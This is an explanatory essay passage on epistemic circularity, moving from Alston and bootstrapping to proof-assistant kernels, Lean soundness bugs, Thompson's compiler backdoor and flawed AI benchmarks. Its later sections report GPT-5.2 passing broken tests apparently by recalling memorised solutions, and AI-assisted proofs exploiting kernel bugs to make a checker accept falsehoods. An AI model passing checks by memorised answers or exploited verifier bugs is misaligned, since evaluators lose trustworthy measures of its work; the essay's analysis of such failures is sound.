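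Alston argues that we can be justified in believing that perception is reliable even if it is basic. This may seem impossible, because an argument can justify its conclusion only if we can be justified in believing the premises first, but Alston thinks we can be. On the principle he considers, Sam is justified in believing that there is a goldfinch if he bases the belief on how things look to him and has no overriding reason to doubt it. He needs no justified belief about his eyes, just as Ana needed none when she saw smoke. Sam does take it for granted that his eyes are reliable, in the sense that he acts as if they are, but he can do that without being justified in believing that they are. The track record can therefore still give him a justification that he did not have before.

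This defence shows only that the circle does not prevent justification if some principle of this kind is true. Alston adds that noticing the circle does not change how good the reasons are, although it may make Sam less confident in them.

The circle does also prevent Sam from using the argument to persuade someone who really distrusts the senses, because she would reject its premises. And it prevents him from achieving what Alston calls "fully reflective justification", which requires him to show that his belief is justified, then that he is justified in accepting every premise he used, and so on until no question remains. If he tries this with perception, he will soon have to use the claim that he is justified in trusting perception as a premise in an argument for that same claim, which is logically circular. Turning to other sources only delays this, since we have few of them and will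 quickly return to one we have already used. Alston concludes that no belief can have this kind of justification. He compares this to tying things down with rope, where we can tie down any belief we like but cannot also tie down every rope we use.

### Bondy's criticism

Someone who checks a crystal ball's claims only by consulting the same crystal ball will find that it is always right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston conceded in a 1993 book that this kind of track record does not help us distinguish trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. In *Against epistemic circularity*, Bondy (2011) thinks this concession leaves nothing worth defending, because if we cannot tell a good argument of this type from a bad one, even the good one gives us no reason to believe its conclusion. He compares it to sniffing milk with a heavy cold. Sour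 milk would smell the same to you, so the lack of a sour smell is no reason to think the milk is fresh.

In a commentary printed with Bondy's paper, Kevin Delaplante and David Alexander reply that this standard leads to scepticism. The victim of a deceiving demon would have the same experiences as we do, so by this standard our experiences would give us no reason to believe in the external world. They also deny that the good and bad arguments have to differ as arguments. The crystal gazer and the person who trusts her eyes reason equally well, but only the second starts from justified beliefs.

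A second objection tries to defeat reliabilism on its own terms. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, asks how reliable it is to infer that a source is reliable from a record that only that source has checked. Crystal balls, tea leaves and gut feelings would all pass this test, so the procedure often leads to false conclusions. A reliabilist should therefore say that the procedure does not justify its conclusions, even when the source happens to be reliable.

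Whether Bondy's objection works depends on what we count as the process. Goldman's recursive clause requires an inference to yield true conclusions when its inputs are true. The last inference, from a long list of a source's successes to its reliability, usually does this. The crystal gazer's inputs are reports that the ball predicted rain and that it rained. Most of these are false, so her mistakes do not count against that inference. Bondy's low truth ratio is for all the steps from consulting a source to trusting it, whereas Goldman assesses each inference separately. Bondy's objection is stronger against a reliabilist who assesses a belief's whole history. Errors build up in long chains of inference, which is a good reason to assess beliefs this way.

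Hilary Kornblith suggested in 2009 that someone might use circular arguments only to support reliable sources, because she was unconsciously sensitive to the difference between reliable and unreliable ones. Bondy allows that her conclusions would be justified, but he credits her sensitivity rather than her arguments. He compares such arguments to a bad hockey stick, which would still be bad even if Wayne Gretzky could play very well with it.

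### Roxanne and easy knowledge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a woman called Roxanne, whose car has an accurate petrol gauge. She has never looked into whether it is accurate and has no evidence either way. Beddor sets out her reasoning like this:

1. On Monday she sees that the gauge reads "full".
2. She infers that the tank is full.
3. She joins the two beliefs, so that she now believes that the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full.
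4. She infers that the gauge was accurate on Monday.
5. She does the same on each day up to Friday, and on Saturday she concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable.

Every step seems to pass Goldman's test. Good eyesight produced the first belief. The inference from the reading to the tank is conditionally reliable because the gauge is accurate. The next two steps are deductions, and induction from a run of successes is normally reliable too. Yet Roxanne has learned nothing all week except what the gauge said. Vogel calls this *bootstrapping* and takes it to refute reliabilism. He was writing about knowledge, but *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* points out that the case is easy to adapt to justification. Adding a condition about defeaters does not obviously help, since Roxanne has no evidence against the gauge.

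The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody in the story doubts the gauge, so we can't explain what is wrong here by saying that circular arguments are fine as reasoning and merely fail to persuade doubters. Richard Fumerton wanted to ban all such reasoning. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" he wrote in 1995, and he took this as a powerful reason to reject externalism.

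Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before the believer is justified in thinking that the source is reliable. Suppose an evidentialist holds that a gauge reading is evidence about the tank even for someone who has no opinion about the gauge. Roxanne can then collect evidence about the tank, compare it with the readings and bootstrap as before. James van Cleve pointed out that coherentists have the problem as well. They may say that her beliefs about the tank become justified only when she also believes that the gauge is reliable, but she can still reach that point by the same reasoning, and the beliefs then become justified together.

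We could rule out bootstrapping by requiring people to be justified in trusting a source before it can justify anything. But as Cohen (2010) explains in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, it seems equally reasonable to say that we need some justified perceptual beliefs before we can be justified in believing that perception is reliable. If each has to come first, we can have neither. Supporting perception from another source would only delay the problem, for the reason Alston gave. If this argument is right, knowledge is either easy or impossible, the two options in the title of a 2003 paper by van Cleve. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, similarly observes that it is difficult to distinguish the problems Fumerton's ban is meant to avoid from the scepticism it produces.

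A compromise would be to require prior support for instruments but not for basic sources, which matches how we usually treat gauges and eyes. But if someone has no way to measure petrol except the gauge, then the gauge is a basic source of her beliefs about petrol. Oddly, the compromise would allow her to bootstrap because she had no other way to measure it.

### What Roxanne did wrong

One diagnosis is that her investigation could not have failed. She believes whatever the gauge shows about the tank, so she would have recorded five successes out of five even with a broken gauge. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* calls this "no-lose epistemology" in its subtitle.

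The diagnosis is nearly right, but a useful test must also be more likely to fail if the gauge is broken than if it works. Suppose Roxanne added a die roll each morning and recorded a failure for the gauge whenever she threw a six. Her investigation could now fail, but it would be no better than before, because a six is equally likely whether or not the gauge works.

In 2010, Jonathan Weisberg proposed a rule he called "No Feedback". It applies when someone infers intermediate beliefs from premises, then draws a conclusion partly from those beliefs. Under this rule, her argument is defeated if the premises would not make the conclusion probable enough without the intermediate beliefs. Roxanne's premises are the five readings, and her intermediate beliefs are about the tank. The readings do not make it probable that the gauge is reliable, so she cannot make it probable by first using them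 to draw conclusions about the tank. In *Proper bootstrapping* (2013), Douven and Kelp think that a blanket ban on this type of reasoning goes too far. They draw on an older debate in the philosophy of science to argue that more modest restrictions would be enough to block the argument against reliabilism.

Michael Bergmann argued in 2006 that anyone who rejects scepticism and thinks some beliefs are justified without inference has to accept some epistemic circles. He therefore tried to separate harmless circles from harmful ones. On his account, a circle is harmful if the believer seriously doubts the source beforehand, or ought to. His example is a juror who doubts whether a witness, Hank, is trustworthy, hears that Hank has described himself as trustworthy, and stops doubting him.

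Bondy replies that Hank's remark would be just as worthless to a juror with no doubts. He also finds it puzzling that, on Bergmann's view, a sceptic could gain justified beliefs about his own faculties by becoming less reflective. Delaplante and Alexander are less sure that the remark is always worthless. If Hank says he is bad at giving directions, we will trust his directions less, so perhaps we should trust them a little more if he says he is good at it.

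A source's statement that it is reliable can be evidence of its reliability if an unreliable source would be less likely to make it. Suppose that 80 in 100 strangers can give good directions and say so, and that 5 of the other 20 admit that they can't, while 15 claim that they can. Of the 95 strangers who claim to be reliable, 80 are, so hearing the claim raises the probability that a stranger is reliable from 80% to about 84%. If all 20 of the others claimed to be reliable too, the probability would stay at 80%.

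Bergmann's distinction does not settle Roxanne's case by itself. She does not doubt the gauge, so whether her circle is harmful depends on whether she ought to. It is harmful if she ought to doubt any instrument she has never checked. Otherwise it is harmless, which is the result Vogel found unacceptable.

Ernest Sosa defends some circular arguments by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge is true belief from a reliable source. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of one's sources and their reliability, and a circular argument can contribute to such a view. Cohen and van Cleve object that this still makes reflective knowledge too easy to get. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can use a track-record argument to gain animal knowledge that her source is reliable, and then add this to her other beliefs to make them coherent enough for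 reflective knowledge, without checking the source any further.

Beddor derives Weisberg's rule from the more general rule of conditionalization. If Roxanne conditionalizes on her total evidence, and the only relevant things that she learns during the week are the readings, her credences will satisfy

credence on Saturday that the gauge is reliable = credence on Sunday that it is reliable, given the five readings

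Roxanne's beliefs about the tank do not appear on the right-hand side, so they cannot raise her confidence beyond what the readings support. Beddor defends conditionalization on grounds of reliability, so a reliabilist can criticize Roxanne for falling short of the reliabilist ideal without adding a special rule against feedback.

The derivation depends on her learning only the readings. If her evidence includes everything she knows, as Williamson holds, and an accurate gauge gives her knowledge about her tank, she also learns on Monday that the tank is full. Conditionalizing on both this and the reading would raise her confidence in the gauge, since a good gauge is more likely than a bad one to be right. So conditionalization rules out bootstrapping only if her evidence is limited to the readings, and Beddor needs a reason for limiting it. One possible reason is that she has access to the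 tank only through the gauge, but a strict externalist may not accept this reason.

### The gauge and the dipstick

Suppose Roxanne thinks the gauge is equally likely to be good, meaning it is right 95% of the time, or broken, meaning it gives random readings. Suppose also that the tank has a 50% chance of being full each day, regardless of whether it was full the day before.

A good gauge reads "full" if the tank is full and the gauge is right, or if the tank is not full and the gauge is wrong, so the probability of a "full" reading is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. A broken gauge also reads "full" half the time. Each reading is therefore equally likely whether the gauge is good or broken, and after a thousand readings Roxanne should still think the gauge has a 50% chance of being good.

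Bootstrapping gives a very different result because Roxanne counts each reading as a success. A success has probability 0.95 with a good gauge and 0.5 with a broken one, so each day she multiplies the odds in favour of the good gauge by 1.9. After five days the odds are about 25 to 1, and she is 96% confident that the gauge is good. She would be just as confident if it were broken. She mistakenly treats the contents of the tank as something she has observed. When the gauge first reads "full", the probability that the tank is full is only 72.5%, the average of 95% and 50%.

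Now suppose that she finds a dipstick. It is right only 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the gauge's. If the gauge is good, the two instruments agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

If the gauge is broken, they agree half the time. Roxanne compares them on ten days, and they agree on eight. To find how much more likely this result is with a good gauge, we multiply the ratios for the eight agreements and the two disagreements:

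(0.77 / 0.5)⁸ × (0.23 / 0.5)² ≈ 6.7

She started with even odds, so the odds that the gauge is good are now about 6.7 to 1, a probability of about 87%. Other results would have led to other conclusions.

| Agreements in ten comparisons | Probability that the gauge is good |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 7 | 67% |
| 8 | 87% |
| 9 | 96% |
| 10 | 99% |

The dipstick is wrong four times as often as a good gauge, and when the two disagree, the dipstick is wrong about 83% of the time. It can still support trust in the gauge, because it would disagree with a broken gauge more often than with a good one. So a verifier need not be more accurate than the thing it checks, although a less accurate verifier requires more comparisons. A dipstick that was right 60% of the time would agree with a good gauge on 59% of days and with a broken one on 50%, so Roxanne would learn very little from ten days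 of comparisons.

The gauge's own readings can also give her some evidence that it is reliable if she knows other things about petrol. Suppose she parks the car in the evening and reads the gauge, then reads it again the next morning. The amount in the tank has not changed, so a good gauge will give the same reading twice about 90% of the time, while a random one will do so half the time. A needle stuck on "full" would pass this test every time, but it would not drop after a long drive. Bondy mentions that ordinary drivers make such checks without thinking about it. They are not bootstrapping, because they combine the gauge's readings with independent beliefs about where petrol goes.

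Someone may ask how Roxanne knows that the dipstick is right 80% of the time, and this brings back the regress of verifiers. She needs less than one might expect. Suppose that the dipstick, too, has only an even chance of being any good, and that it is otherwise random. There are four equally likely combinations of good and bad instruments. Agreement has probability 0.77 if both are good and 0.5 in the other three cases, so eight agreements in ten are about 6.7 times as likely if both are good as in any other case. The probability that the gauge is good becomes

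(6.7 + 1) / (6.7 + 3) ≈ 79%

and the probability that the dipstick is good rises to 79% as well. She did not have to certify either instrument before using it to check the other. Coherentists are right that beliefs from different sources can support one another in this way.

But this calculation assumes the errors are independent. If both instruments took their readings from the same faulty float, they would agree every time, and Roxanne would become more confident in both for no good reason. Counting more agreements would not reveal the fault. She would have to look at how the instruments work or compare them with something that did not use the float. Model judges can share errors for similar reasons.

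Perception is in a better position than Roxanne's gauge was during the first week, because Sam's first look at the goldfinch can conflict with his second look, or with what he hears. If our senses were haphazard, such conflicts would be common. The fact that our senses usually agree is therefore evidence that they are not haphazard, even though we have to use them to discover this agreement. It is not evidence against a demon who deceives all our senses consistently, because they would then agree just as often. How confident we should be that there is no such demon depends on our starting credences, and according to Beddor, those are justified only if they are accurate enough across situations like ours. If Sam tries to show that his credences meet this condition by describing the world he lives in, he will be relying on his senses again.

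## Checking chains that end in a small trusted core

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. A program may need a long search to factor 2,491 into 47 × 53, but anyone can confirm the result with one multiplication, without trusting the search. Mathematicians use the same idea to limit the regress of verifiers. They let large, complicated programs look for proofs and trust only a small program that checks them.

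### The kernel of a proof assistant

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing proofs in a formal language, where each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. People rarely write out every step. They give instructions such as "simplify both sides", and large search programs called *tactics* work out the details. A small central program, the *kernel*, then checks the result. Suppose line 8 of a proof is "if *n* is divisible by 4, then *n* is even", and line 9 is "*n* is divisible by 4". A tactic proposes "*n* is even" as line 10, and the kernel accepts it only if the symbols fit the rule that "B" follows from "if A then B" and "A". A faulty tactic can waste hours on steps that the kernel rejects, but it can't make a sound kernel accept an invalid step.

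A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if its proofs can be verified by an independent checker that is simple enough for a sceptic to read or even write. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who began building such systems in the 1960s. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, argues that such a checker lets readers rely on understanding a short program instead of understanding the proof. The program has to be short for this to help. Pollack recalls a remark that the code of one early system, NQTHM, was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs. By contrast, Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* reports that the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines.

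Pollack's example was a stranger who hands you some files and says they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Something similar happened in 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's AI model, Claude, wrote a proof in 11 days for the proof assistant Lean. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 12 years to finish. Reading HOL Light's kernel at that pace would take less than an hour and a half, though Lean's kernel is larger and reading code is not the same as understanding it.

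A kernel also makes the risk of error depend on one program instead of thousands of separate judgments. Ana's conclusions became less likely to be true with each inference. Similarly, if a referee judged each of the 29,500 theorems correctly 99.9% of the time, and her mistakes were independent, her chance of making none would be less than one in a trillion. A correct kernel makes no mistakes however long the proof is, but one with a bug may accept a false theorem from which every other statement follows.

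### What a reader still has to trust

Pollack separates two questions. A machine can answer whether the files contain a valid proof in the stated logic. It can't settle whether the theorem means what its author claims, because the claim is in ordinary mathematical language. Anyone who accepts the result therefore relies on several things:

- the kernel, which must apply the rules correctly, and the logic itself, which must not lead to contradictions
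- the compiler, which translates the kernel's code into machine instructions, and the operating system that runs them
- the hardware, whose behaviour is a matter of physics
- the match between the formal statement and the intended claim, including the software that displays the statement to the reader.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a proof also relies on the compiler. Lean has an option that runs compiled code and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom, which is accepted without proof. The security company found a mismatch in a function that extracts part of a text. Given an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition produced an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole original. Together these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and the company used this contradiction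 to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel checked the proof correctly, but the added axiom was false. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this "proof" included the extra one. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Compiling the same kernel with different compilers and running it on different machines protects against many faults in the compiler and the hardware. Pollack thinks it unlikely that a fault in one computing platform would make a checker accept a false proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would make the same mistake. But a bug in the kernel's own code will be present on every platform.

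### Why the kernel cannot close the chain

The proof assistant's logic and its code each present an obstacle to ending the regress by having the assistant prove that its own kernel is trustworthy.

Let S be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and has rules that a program can check. S is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, implies that a consistent S can't prove its own consistency. *Soundness* is the stronger claim that everything S proves is true. A sound system is consistent, since it can't prove falsehoods such as 0 = 1. So a consistent S can't prove its own soundness either. An inconsistent S can prove both, because it can prove anything, so a system's proof of its own consistency would not be reassuring.

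Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, applies to single statements. If S proves "if S proves P, then P", then by the theorem S already proves P. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, within S, to "if S proves L, then P". Gödel's methods for constructing self-referring sentences guarantee that such a sentence exists.

1. S can show that if it proves L, it also proves P. A proof of L gives a proof of "if S proves L, then P". It also gives a proof that S proves L, since S can check the steps. These two together yield P.
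2. We assumed that S proves "if S proves P, then P". Combining this with step 1, S proves "if S proves L, then P".
3. That sentence is equivalent to L, so S has proved L.
4. S can therefore prove that S proves L.
5. From steps 2 and 4, S proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", the assumption amounts to a proof in S that S is consistent, and the conclusion is that S proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's theorem again. In general, a system can prove that its own proofs of a statement are correct only if it can already prove that statement, so proving them correct adds no support for the statement.

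A soundness proof for S therefore needs a system T with an assumption that S lacks. Typically T is a stronger set theory, in which one can describe a collection of objects that satisfy all of S's axioms. But T can't prove its own soundness, so proving T sound takes a still stronger system, and so on. And if T includes everything in S, any contradiction in S is also in T, and T would then prove S sound even though it isn't. T doesn't have to include all of S, though. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent by adding one powerful principle of induction to an otherwise much weaker system, but his readers still had to accept that principle.

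Gödel's theorem leaves open whether a proof assistant could prove that its kernel's *code* follows the rules of its logic. This is an ordinary claim about a program, and the logic may well be strong enough to prove it. But the proof would be long enough to need a checker, and a bug in that checker might let it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Pollack says that relying on such a proof "cannot be well founded". It is circular in the same way as a track-record argument for perception. He suggests that one might start with a computer simple enough for a person to understand completely, and use it to check a more realistic one. We would still have to trust something at the start, but it would be smaller.

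### What verified checkers establish

HOL Light has the longest history of such proofs. Its creator, John Harrison, verified a version of the kernel without its rules for introducing new definitions. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added these rules in *HOL with Definitions* and extended the soundness proof to a working implementation. *Candle* (2025) presents a complete clone of HOL Light and proves, at the level of machine code, that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic HOL Light uses.

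With this result, users no longer have to trust a compiler separately, but they still have to trust the proof assistant that checked the theorem, which has its own kernel and runs on its own computer. The theorem describes a mathematical model of a processor, so it does not rule out errors caused by faulty chips. The soundness proof also assumes a large enough universe of sets, which higher-order logic cannot prove exists by itself, as Gödel's theorem would lead us to expect. A valid theorem may also differ from the one its author meant to prove.

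Lean4Lean gives a different kind of support. Carneiro (2024) describes it as the first complete checker for the current version of Lean other than the official one. It can check all of Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, though it runs 20% to 50% slower than the official checker. Because Lean4Lean is written in Lean, one can use Lean to prove things about it, but the paper reports only initial steps in that direction. So the paper established that a second program also accepts Mathlib's proofs.

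Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of Mathlib is presumably correct, and a checker that accepted everything would agree with the official one on every proof in it. The Lean Kernel Arena tests whether independent checkers also reject bad proofs by running them on both valid and invalid ones. It ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject.

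### Trusting trust

Even someone who has read every line of a checker's source code has not read the machine code that runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how much can hide between the two. Compilers are often written in the language they compile, so people use the old version of a compiler to produce the new one. Thompson's attack takes advantage of this:

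1. Change the compiler's source code so that it recognizes the program that checks passwords on login, and adds a secret password for the attacker whenever it compiles it.
2. Change it further so that it also recognizes its own source code, and adds both of these changes whenever it compiles that.
3. Compile this altered source code and install the resulting compiler.
4. Restore the original, innocent source code.

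Anyone who now inspects the source code will find nothing wrong. But if they recompile it, the installed compiler will put both changes back into the new compiler. Thompson concluded that reading source code can't protect you from untrusted code, and that the same attack could work at lower levels, including the hardware. A corrupt compiler could likewise recognize a proof checker and make it accept a falsehood the attacker chose.

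David Wheeler developed a defence and set it out fully in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It applies to a suspect compiler, A, that is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code, *s*, with A itself. The defence requires another compiler, T, from a different origin.

1. Compile *s* with T. Call the result B. Its machine code will differ from A's because T translates programs differently, but it should behave as *s* specifies.
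2. Compile *s* again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A has no hidden changes, A and B behave the same way, so they compile *s* into identical machine code and C equals A, provided that compiling the same thing twice always gives the same result. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes and T does not, C will be clean and differ from A. Wheeler tried the method on real compilers, including one that had been deliberately corrupted, and it detected the corruption.

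T can be slow, and it can even corrupt other programs, as long as it does not corrupt *s* in the same way as A. The less accurate dipstick could test Roxanne's gauge for a similar reason. But a match between C and A only shows that A corresponds to its source code. If someone wrote the secret password openly into *s*, C would still equal A, and a person would have to read *s* to find it.

### Kernel bugs and independent checkers

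Researchers found several serious bugs in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A malicious program running alongside the kernel could use this bug to prove any statement, though such a program already had cruder ways to do so. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

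The next bug did affect comparator. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparently complete "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. The disproof exploited a gap in how the kernel handled certain definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix within an hour. The developers say that five of the twelve kernel changes in their August release fix soundness problems, including the two July bugs, and that two of those five problems affected users of comparator.

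An independent checker, nanoda, did not share the July flaw and would have rejected a proof that relied on it alone. But as Lean's release notes explain, nanoda had a different bug at the time, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. If two checkers each accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, only one bad proof in a million will get past both. That figure doesn't apply when somebody knows both bugs, because they can write a proof that both checkers accept. Using different checkers therefore protects well against accidental errors, but less well against people or models that search for bugs.

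The bugs are therefore only weak evidence against theorems that people proved in good faith, since an ordinary proof is unlikely to contain such an exploit by chance. They are a better reason to recheck proofs from untrusted programs. AI models now help find these bugs, so we should probably expect more to be found and more attempts to exploit them.

### The theorem and the claim

Even with a perfect kernel, people could misunderstand what a theorem means. In a 2017 message preserved by The Mail Archive, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, calls the kernel "no defence whatever against misrepresentation or misunderstanding". Small conventions can mislead readers. For natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 is 0, so "*a* − *b* = 0" does not imply that *a* and *b* are equal. Someone may also mistakenly include conditions that nothing satisfies. Any theorem about all whole numbers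 greater than 2 and less than 2 is true because there are no such numbers.

A reader can check whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem without reading the whole proof. According to Pollack, she needs to read only the statement, the assumptions the theorem depends on, and the definitions the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. For Fermat's Last Theorem these are short, since they involve only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic also used comparator to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, which many mathematicians have had the chance to examine. Statements in more advanced areas may depend on long chains of definitions, any of which could be wrong.

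OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows the difference a formal proof makes. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs", and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results. In August, OpenAI had released a smaller set of results with a Lean proof for every argument, according to the company's statement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

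Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of the October release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits the company's own audit with finding the errors, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. Kernels are very good at catching mistakes like a wrong sign, which a tired referee can easily miss. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but worried about the majority that had no Lean proof.

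When a result has a Lean proof, a reader mainly has to check that the formal statement is the right one, whereas without one the reader must also check every step of the argument or trust someone who has. But a Lean proof supports the theorem, not necessarily the manuscript that comes with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen examined OpenAI's September solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no kernel has checked.

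### Is it reasonable to stop at the kernel?

A process reliabilist can let the chain end at the kernel, provided that believing theorems because the kernel accepts them is a reliable process. The kernel's small size matters only because short programs tend to contain fewer mistakes. The reliabilist must specify the process, since "believing what Lean accepts" may be extremely reliable for proofs by honest mathematicians and much less so for files from a program that may have exploited a bug. Somebody who has read about the July bug and still uses the old version to check such files has a defeater, even if the files turn out to be fine. The belief "OpenAI has solved this problem" also depends on a person's reading of the formal statement, so the process that produces it may have a much lower truth ratio than the kernel.

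Pollack's own standard is closer to internalism. He starts from the view that belief in a theorem requires a personal experience of understanding, and he wants readers to get it from the checker if they can't get it from the proof. Someone who has read a small kernel and understood why it accepts only valid steps has the kind of reason that BonJour demanded. But this reason doesn't extend to the compiler and the hardware, which nobody can understand completely. Pollack concedes that machine-checked mathematics rests on empirical knowledge in a way that reading a proof does not, although a reader also depends on her brain to recognize symbols and remember earlier lines. He says this difference arises because we demand more justification when we believe a proof indirectly, which he calls "paradoxical."

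Most people who rely on Lean have never read its kernel. A modest internalist can still count them as justified if they know that experts have examined it, that independent checkers agree with it, and that its developers repair bugs quickly. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, is wary of treating mathematicians' acceptance of a proof as enough, and likens this to "justification by faith". He adds that getting a proof past a machine is usually harder than convincing a knowledgeable mathematician, because the machine does not allow gaps. That is a good reason to trust the kernel, but it rests on experience, and the evidence came from other people and other programs.

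A stricter internalist, who wants a reason for every reason, will not be satisfied with any kernel, because no system can supply the last reason for trusting itself. A larger kernel or a stronger logic would not help her. A small core does leave her with far fewer things to doubt. The last of these is the statement of the theorem, which she can read in a few minutes for a theorem like Fermat's.

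## Estimating a judge's accuracy without a trusted answer key

Few tasks have a verifier as strict as a proof kernel. When a model repairs a program or answers an exam question, developers usually measure the accuracy of the model or its judge against an answer key, which makes the key the last verifier in the chain. In 2026, audits of three well-known benchmarks (standard problem sets for testing models) found that a large share of the problems were faulty.

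### Answer keys that failed their own checks

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real open-source programs. The model gets a description of the fault and the program's code, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. OpenAI had already cleaned up an older benchmark to make this one, by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

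OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, which covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a good repair that used another name would fail. In another, the description covered one fault but the tests checked for three.

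The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model often failed, where we would expect more bad tests. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. The engineers did not examine the 362 problems outside this group. Still, the best models score about 81%, so bad tests could explain most of their remaining failures.

Some models passed the bad tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a detail from the program's later release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions. A model that remembers the answer may therefore pass these tests even when a model that reasons well would fail them.

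OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

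Some of these tests were too strict, and others were so lax that they let incomplete repairs pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose lax tests as the main problem, but the agents did so for only 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of all tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

The research organization Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, after people had checked the results. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

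An earlier correction shows how to catch an error like this. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one public problem was misstated, and several models had given 281,718,171,540, the right answer to the problem as worded. Several models are unlikely to reach the same twelve-digit number by chance, so their agreement was some evidence of a fault in the problem or its key, even before anyone worked out the answer.

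### What agreement can reveal

Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on the same outputs, and that one is right with probability p and the other with probability q. If their errors are independent, we can find the probability a that they agree as we did for Roxanne's gauge and dipstick:

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

We can rearrange this as

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 measures how much better a judge is than a coin flip. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. The formula therefore multiplies the two judges' advantages over guessing.

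We can see how a faulty answer key distorts a measurement by treating the key as a second judge. If 30% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect judge agrees with it only 70% of the time, and a judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with it 66% of the time. Anyone who trusted the key would think both judges were poor and would hardly notice the difference between them.

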